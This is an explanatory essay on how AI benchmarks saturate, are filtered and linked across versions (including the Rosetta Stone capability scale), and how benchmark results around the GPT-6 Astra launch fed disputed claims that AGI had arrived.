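Keeping the items private prevents models from training on them, but someone has to run every test and outsiders can't check the items for faults. ARC Prize set up a verified testing programme overseen by a panel of academics. Privacy doesn't prevent saturation when systems really improve, as the 91.25% score on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles shows. Akhtar and colleagues found no difference in saturation between private and public benchmarks, but only four of their 60 were private, too few to show whether privacy helps.

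Freshly written items are another defence against memorization. The AIME mathematics competition supplies 30 new questions a year at no cost to evaluators, and Artificial Analysis replaced the 2024 questions in its index with the 2025 ones in August 2025. The new questions stayed in the index for only five months. New questions don't help once models can solve questions of that kind, and one year's paper may be harder than another's. Programs can generate far more items. The designers of a customer-service test once used in the index selected 114 tasks from 2,285 generated ones. However, generated tasks tend to share a structure that a developer can train for.

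Making a harder subset of a test takes little work because the items already exist. Artificial Analysis now uses the 40 hardest of the 70 problems in CritPt, a physics benchmark. The standard error from the choice of problems is about 8 points for a score of 50% on the subset, compared with 6 points for the same score on the full set. The subset also leaves out the easier problems, where a failure would reveal a surprising gap.

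Long tasks can stay difficult for longer, but they are expensive to write, run and grade. For example, a model may take up to 500 turns on each office task in AA-Briefcase. The benchmark's 91 tasks come from only four fictional projects, so they provide less independent evidence than 91 unrelated tasks would. The projects last several weeks, but the model starts each task without its earlier work, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can keep a project going for weeks.

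New tests also need new human baselines. ARC Prize paid its 486 ARC-AGI-3 testers $115 a session, so it must have spent about $56,000 or more on them, before bonuses and the cost of designing the games.

### Choosing items because models fail them

The quickest way to make a test hard is to discard every item that current models can answer. Humanity's Last Exam did this, and the University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* describes it as designed to probe what today's AI cannot do. ARC Prize says its series measures the "residual gap" between current AI and general intelligence. Each version therefore concentrates on whatever models are still bad at. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but the scores are a poor guide to overall ability.

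Suppose a designer has many candidate items in two domains and keeps only those that an old model fails. A new model solves every item the old one solved and a few more.

| | Mathematics | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, all candidates | 90% | 40% |
| New model, all candidates | 95% | 46% |
| Old model, kept items | 0% | 0% |
| New model, kept items | 50% | 10% |

The filter hides a 50-point difference between the old model's two abilities. It also makes mathematics appear to improve five times as much as negotiation, although negotiation actually improved slightly more. The new model solved half of the few remaining mathematics items, but only a tenth of the many remaining negotiation items.

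Luck can also produce apparent progress. A model with an even chance on each of 100 items will fail about 50 of them on one attempt. If the designer keeps only those 50, the same model will solve about half of them next time without having improved. Selecting items this way also puts the models used for the selection at a disadvantage against equally good models that fail different items.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that leading models gained 30 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam in a year. This is strong evidence of progress on questions that earlier models failed, but it can't show how much models improved on expert questions in general. To measure that, a designer could keep a random sample of the candidate questions, including those that models already answer, and report its results separately. Alternatively, the designer could filter questions by how hard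 they are for people.

### Joining old and new tests

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, place models and tests on one scale, even when no model has taken every test. They give each model *m* a capability *C*ₘ, and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D*_b and a slope *α*_b. The predicted score is

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(*α*_b(*C*ₘ − *D*_b)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

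A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A steep slope means the items are similarly difficult, so a small increase in capability takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them.

Like Elo ratings, the scale has no natural zero, so Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old common-sense test, to 0 and its slope to 1. A program then finds the remaining values that best fit all the known scores.

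Suppose an old test has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Models 1 and 2 have taken both the old test and a new one, while Models 3 and 4 have taken only the new test.

| | Old test | New test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 73% | 5% | 1.0 |
| Model 2 | 88% | 27% | 2.0 |
| Model 3 | Not taken | 73% | 3.0 |
| Model 4 | Not taken | 88% | 3.5 |

To reverse the equation, the evaluator takes the natural logarithm of the odds of success. Model 1's odds on the old test are 73 to 27, so its capability is about 1. The same calculation gives Model 2 a capability of about 2. On the new test, their log odds are about −3 and −1. One more unit of capability therefore adds 2 to the log odds, so the new test's slope is 2. Model 2 would reach even odds with another half unit of capability, so the new test's difficulty is 2.5. Model 3's log odds are 1, which puts its capability half a unit above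 the test's difficulty, at 3.0. The same method puts Model 4's capability at 3.5.

The equation predicts that Models 3 and 4 would score 95% and 97% on the old test, a gap of only two points. They scored 15 points apart on the new test.

At least two models must take both tests because the new test has two unknowns, but in practice two are far too few. If Model 1 had scored 8% on the new test, perhaps by guessing three more answers correctly out of 100, Model 3's estimated capability would rise from 3.0 to 3.4. The linking models should also score well away from 0% and 100% on both tests, since small errors matter most at the extremes. Evaluators therefore need to introduce a replacement before the old test is saturated. Once every model that can do the new test scores 98% on the old one, their scores provide little information for linking the two tests.

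Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations, and left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The scale explained 85% of the variation in the logarithms of METR's time horizons. Epoch AI, where three of the five authors work, uses the same method with rescaled numbers for its regularly updated Epoch Capabilities Index.

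The method can also test for changes in the speed of progress. By its estimate, the yearly gain roughly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units. But in simulated data with no acceleration, it still raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, so the finding needs support from other evidence. METR's trend, which also seems to have steepened in 2024, provides some.

Ho and colleagues say the newest tests probably look harder than they are, because few models have done well on them yet. Wrong answer keys cause a different error, since the equation assumes that a perfect model scores 100%. If 10% of the old test's keys were wrong, a model that knew 98% of the answers would score only 88%. The method would rate its capability at 2.0 instead of 3.9.

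### What a single line leaves out

Putting every test on one scale assumes that each model has a single general capability. Ho and colleagues don't believe this is strictly true, and their results show exceptions. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. The combined score hides these differences. It also depends on the choice of tests, and this collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

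Specialized models can also distort the link between tests. If the only models that have taken both a general test and a new coding test are unusually good at coding, the method will underestimate how hard the coding test is. It will then underestimate the capability of a later model with ordinary coding skills. The link is most reliable when both tests measure much the same ability, as the first two versions of ARC-AGI roughly do. A program could calculate a link between ARC-AGI-3 and a test of invention, but the result would not show that the two measure the same thing. Separate scales for coding, vision and other domains would avoid some of these problems, though each would need enough models that have taken more than one of its tests.

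### A maintenance procedure

Before publishing a test, evaluators should decide when they will retire it. A reasonable rule is to stop using it for rankings when an item-by-item comparison can't distinguish between several developers' best models and an audit finds that faulty items cause most of the remaining failures. If the best models have similar scores well below the attainable maximum, the test is worth keeping because it may distinguish between later models.

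A test that no longer separates the leading systems can still check for ordinary competence. To claim that a system matches the median worker on 90 of 100 kinds of task, an evaluator still needs to test the kinds that every leading system passes. These tests can also show when a new model has lost an old skill, and they may still separate cheaper models. Artificial Analysis kept running IFBench, a test of following instructions, on new models after removing it from its index.

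The evaluator should carry over some old items to the replacement test as anchors. These should be private, have expert-checked answers, and together cover every domain. Most should be items that some current models pass and others fail, with a few easy ones to detect lost skills. If one anchor suddenly becomes much easier than the rest, it has probably leaked, and the evaluator should drop it before calculating the link between old and new scores.

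The evaluator should run several models of different strengths, from different developers, on the complete old and new versions of the test under the same conditions. The evaluator should then publish both scores for each model, explain what changed in the test, and estimate the uncertainty of any conversion between the two scales. For example, the evaluator might report that eight models scored 6 to 11 points lower on version 5 than on version 4. On a graph, the evaluator should end the old line and start a new one, with the overlapping scores visible on both. If the new version measures a different ability, the evaluator should give the new line a different name and not convert scores between versions.

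## How benchmark results shape public claims about AI intelligence

Most people learn how capable a model is from a company's announcement or a headline rather than from benchmark reports, and each retelling tends to drop some of the conditions attached to the scores. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with a long list of test results. By September 8, news outlets were running headlines that artificial general intelligence had arrived.

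### What companies choose to announce

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded the benchmarks that 11 major developers mentioned when they announced 139 models in 2025. The developers used 231 different benchmarks. Of these, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one company's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) in the announcement of a single model. Even the most popular test, the AIME 2025 mathematics questions, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements.

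These figures somewhat exaggerate how hard it is to compare rival models, because the sample includes models that generate images, audio or video as well as text, and those need different tests. The number of tests that two competing chatbots have in common would be a more direct measure. But with so many tests to choose from, a company can nearly always find some that favour its model. If two models are equally good and each has a 50% chance of leading on any given test, each company will have about ten wins to advertise after 20 tests.

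Companies also choose how to label a test. The LiveCodeBench paper describes the benchmark as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of announcements presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes called it a test of reasoning. xAI first listed it under "Coding" and later under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". These labels aren't all wrong, since programming problems require reasoning. But a reader who sees one model's "reasoning" score and another's "coding" score could easily think they measure two abilities, when both come from the same test.

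About three quarters of the announcements cited at least one of five popular tests of general knowledge and reasoning. Baack and colleagues found that 30% of the questions in these tests were about science and 3% were about art and design. One of the five, GPQA Diamond, covers only physics, chemistry and biology. Two others, MMMU and MMLU-Pro, are intended to track progress towards "Expert AGI", the third level on Google DeepMind's scale. A company that cites these tests can therefore suggest that it is approaching AGI without using the term.

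A test can stay popular after its faults are known. In July 2025, the research organization FutureHouse estimated that 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the exam's mentions in company announcements came after that estimate.

Baack and colleagues conclude that benchmarks in announcements now work mainly as "flexible narrative devices" for telling a story of progress. The inconsistent choices and labels support this, though they don't show that anyone meant to mislead. The study leaves out the longer technical documents where companies often report more results, and one researcher sorted the benchmarks into categories before the others reviewed them.

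### From "not unreasonable" to "has arrived"

OpenAI's own launch posts for Astra didn't mention AGI. The posts claimed record scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics problems), ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar games) and Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks), according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). In *GPT‑6 Astra*, Willison (2026) was most impressed by the 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, but noted that Anthropic's rival model, Claude Fable 5, had no published result on that test. The score therefore couldn't show which of the two models was better.

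At a briefing for reporters, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He added that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. His evidence included Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 and its speed at filling in forms and working through spreadsheets. In an interview quoted by AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), he said more directly, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

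On September 6, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web points out that Huang dropped Brockman's hedge. Huang said that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were coming, but he did not define AGI or name a test for it. By the next morning the post had more than 10 million views.

Huang had made a similar declaration on Lex Fridman's podcast in March, which caused an argument about how to measure AGI (Fortune, 2026). His evidence then was the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. The March claim that AGI had already arrived contradicts the claim that Astra brought it in September.

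News stories followed within days, including *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) from Fox Business and *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) from Fortune. Both headlines correctly attribute the claim to Huang, but neither includes a definition of AGI or a score, so readers who see only the headline cannot judge whether the claim is true.

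Huang also had a financial interest in the claim, because Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and sells it chips. That doesn't make him wrong, as The Next Web says, but it is a good reason to ask for evidence. OpenAI's leaders also differed in how they spoke about AGI. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

### How the critics replied

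Astra's most striking score was on ARC Prize's benchmark, yet ARC Prize said on launch day that it was not claiming Astra was AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra's result is strong evidence that it learns one kind of game efficiently, but that definition covers far more than games.

Other critics predicted failures that nobody had yet measured. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model impressive and a genuine advance, but expected it to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. Marcus thought it would do best where answers are easy to check, and said the key unknown was how robust its new abilities were.

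Marcus also pointed to a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher. At the end of 2024 they had agreed on ten very different tasks and said that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of general intelligence. As far as Marcus knew, no AI had yet done any of them. Marcus complained that Huang's post offered "no evidence and no definitions".

The AGI Society, a research organization, made the most systematic comparison on September 10, when it set Astra's published results beside tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. These included Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as a person in conversation, and Nils Nilsson's employment test, which measures whether a machine can do the jobs people are paid to do. For the imitation game, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. It found that nobody had directly tested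 Astra on several of the proposed dimensions, and that no generally accepted test of AGI exists.

The comparison also separates Astra from OpenAI's other systems. Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model produced the proof and Astra helped formalize and verify it, so the result doesn't show that Astra could have found the proof itself.

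### 97.6% and 41.4%

OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which consists of tasks in business software. The launch posts featured the FrontierMath score, and people arguing that AGI had arrived relied on similar evidence from mathematics and games. The AutomationBench score would have supported critics' argument that Astra would struggle with ordinary work, but Marcus's first reply relied on a prediction about such tasks and didn't cite the score. Even the AGI Society, which gave both scores in its text, didn't include AutomationBench among the four results it displayed most prominently.

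The gap between the scores suggests, but doesn't prove, that Astra has a jagged profile. The tests differ in difficulty, so comparing the scores would require a human baseline for each. Very few people could solve problems like those in FrontierMath. If competent office workers could complete 90% of the AutomationBench tasks, Astra would be far ahead of most people on FrontierMath but far behind office workers on AutomationBench. If office workers could complete only 40%, Astra would be about level with them on AutomationBench.

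The AutomationBench score is more relevant to the definition in OpenAI's charter, which concerns economically valuable work, because far more people are paid to use business software than to solve research problems in mathematics. According to The Next Web, Brockman was using another OpenAI definition, "systems generally smarter than humans". Speaking to Information Age, Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney asked which humans that meant, what Astra had to be smarter at, and with which tools. Neither score can confirm or refute the claim until someone answers those questions.

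### The case that AI is already generally intelligent

The best argument that AGI is already here appeared seven months before Astra, in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a *Nature* comment by two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist. They define general intelligence informally as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but argue that clear cases are still easy to recognize. For example, people have general intelligence, while a pocket calculator lacks it despite its superhuman arithmetic.

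Chen and colleagues then argue that critics should judge machines by the same kind of evidence as people. People infer each other's intelligence from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head, and no single test settles the matter. The paper cites a Turing test from March 2025 in which judges identified GPT-4.5 as human 73% of the time, more often than they did the real humans. It also cites gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, help with proving theorems, and scientific hypotheses that experiments later confirmed. We credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than this.

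On this view, many familiar objections demand more of machines than of people. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the comment at length, including several of its replies to these objections. Language models make things up, but people also have false memories and often state them confidently. Models need far more examples than children do, but a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took one year. Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it.

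The argument is strongest as a comparison between a model and one person. No individual could do most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, which range from architecture to animation, so failing many of them doesn't by itself rule out general intelligence. Leading models now plausibly qualify if "a human" in the definition means one ordinary adult, at least for tasks that fit into one session, but a system that fails most of those projects is still some way from qualifying if the definition covers all the cognitive work that people can collectively do.

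The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects that good answers alone can't establish intelligence. In principle, a machine could pass any typed test by looking up its replies in an enormous table that lists a suitable one for every possible message, and nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin therefore argues that how a system produces its answers is relevant evidence, and that considering it isn't prejudice against machines.

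The look-up table example shows that behaviour doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. It is a weaker objection to evidence from actual models, because a model that proves a previously unproved theorem can't have copied the proof from a table of known answers. It also doesn't affect claims about competence, because an employer can check whether a system reconciles accounts correctly without knowing whether it understands them.

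Other replies concern the definition. Daniel Story points out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by comparison with humans but dismiss a demand for physical skills as biased towards humans. Will Conner argues that general intelligence may require a system to form new goals and pursue them in unfamiliar situations, which Chen and colleagues concede that current models don't do independently. They reply that an oracle that only answers questions could still be intelligent, but Conner thinks this needs much more argument. Chen and colleagues also say that people would call a disembodied alien or a brain in a vat intelligent, and Conner objects that either might be intelligent without being *generally* intelligent. *Turing cycles* (2026) similarly objects that the comment slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term with its own history and associations.

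Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, would date AGI even earlier. His reasoning, as Musser explains it in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, is that the first large language models were already general, though not very good, because people could ask them to do almost anything in words. This use of "general" is consistent, but it sets a very low standard. AGI arrived years before Astra by that standard, and its arrival is little evidence that a system can do anyone's job.

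Joscha Bach, an early advocate of AGI research, disagrees with Agüera y Arcas. Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from less reading than a person needs, whereas current models train on much of the internet. As in the chess master example, the disagreement is partly about whether intelligence means what a system can do or how efficiently it learned to do it, so a better score on FrontierMath wouldn't resolve it.

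### When critics move the goalposts

People who think AI has met the standard for intelligence often accuse their critics of moving the goalposts. Chen and colleagues say some sceptical hypotheses "retreat before each new success". The accusation has some basis in history. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes how people treated chess as a stand-in for thinking until Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then suddenly gave it less weight.

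It was reasonable to drop chess as a test of general ability after Deep Blue's match, which showed that a program could play superbly and do nothing else. Replacing chess with another test would have been an evasion if nobody had explained what was wrong with chess, or if most people would also have failed the new test.

A similar dispute followed *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2023 paper by Microsoft researchers about an early version of GPT-4. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, the two sides largely agreed about what the model could do but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. The claim of "sparks" was hard to refute because it had no threshold. Two and a half years later, Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4 at 27% against a published definition, a result that both sides could have accepted without changing their view.

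The same framework, published in June 2026, offers a way to distinguish a correction from an evasion. It rates definitions of AGI on five criteria:

- whether competent people could agree on the result of a test
- whether the definition requires breadth
- whether it says if the system must act autonomously
- whether it specifies the standard or group for comparison
- whether the rule stays stable over time

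A rule can change and still be stable, but the people who write it must set the threshold before they see the results, record each revision, keep old results interpretable and apply new rules only to later systems. The framework separately records who wrote the definition, who benefits from a verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check it and who may change it.

One claim rated under the framework is that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passes if AGI is defined by performance on a chosen set of tasks, but it fails under *A Definition of AGI*, which also uses a well-educated adult as its standard but requires the system to match that adult across all ten domains. The comparison with a well-educated adult makes the claim sound demanding, but the claim requires much less than that comparison normally implies.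 The evidence is from 2024 and 2025, so the verdicts may not hold for newer models, though the claim's ambiguity remains. One person designed the framework, chose the definitions and assigned the ratings, and nobody has yet tested whether independent raters would agree. Statements with no measurable content, such as Huang's, don't get a rating.

Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus had helped to write *A Definition of AGI* in 2025, but answered the claims about Astra with the ten tasks from the bet. Some of those tasks, such as writing Pulitzer-quality books and making Nobel-quality discoveries, are beyond nearly everyone, which is a fair objection to treating the list as a minimum for human-level intelligence. But the bet dates from 2024, so Marcus didn't invent it to exclude Astra. Marcus had two published standards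 and chose the harder one. Reporting how Astra did on both would have been more informative.

Forrester, a consulting firm, judged Astra by criteria it had published in August 2025 and concluded that AGI had arrived. Forrester deserves credit for fixing the criteria in advance. But its first stage, "competent AGI", only requires a system to work effectively within a specific domain and under close supervision. A specialist system could meet that definition, so it requires little general ability. Forrester also admits that Astra loses whatever it learns during a session when the session ends.

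ARC Prize has replaced its test each time models came close to solving it. These changes were mostly corrections rather than retreats, because it published its reasons for each version before testing new models. Its definition of intelligence also implies that the series should end when nobody can find a skill that people learn more efficiently than machines.

Companies can also change what counts as AGI, sometimes with a great deal of money at stake. In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology would last until OpenAI declared AGI and an independent panel verified it. A vague definition of AGI could have led to a very expensive dispute under that agreement. A new agreement in April 2026 made the licence non-exclusive and stopped tying the remaining payments to technological milestones.

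### Questions to ask about a headline

These questions apply to any claim that a system has reached general intelligence. The answers here are for Revell's headline, which reports Huang's declaration.

| Question | Answer for "AGI has arrived" |
|---|---|
| Who made the claim, and what might they gain? | Huang, whose company sells chips to OpenAI and has invested in it |
| Which system does it concern? | GPT-6 Astra, and not the stronger internal model that produced OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof |
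| What definition does it use? | None |
| What evidence does it give? | Huang's post gave the number of chips, but no test for AGI |
| Who chose and ran the tests? | OpenAI chose the results in its launch posts. ARC Prize ran ARC-AGI-3, and OpenAI reported the FrontierMath and AutomationBench scores itself |
| What were the conditions? | On ARC-AGI-3, 99.9% with OpenAI's own conversation settings and 62.7% with the standard harness |
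| How do people do on the same tests? | ARC Prize measured this for its games. The AGI Society's summary gives no human scores for FrontierMath or AutomationBench |
| What were the weakest results? | 41.4% on AutomationBench was the lowest of the scores the AGI Society listed |
| What result would show that the claim is false? | Huang didn't say |

A headline that fit the evidence might have been "OpenAI's new model masters unfamiliar games but scores 41% on office software". It is slightly shorter than the original, and anyone with access to the model and the tests could check it.
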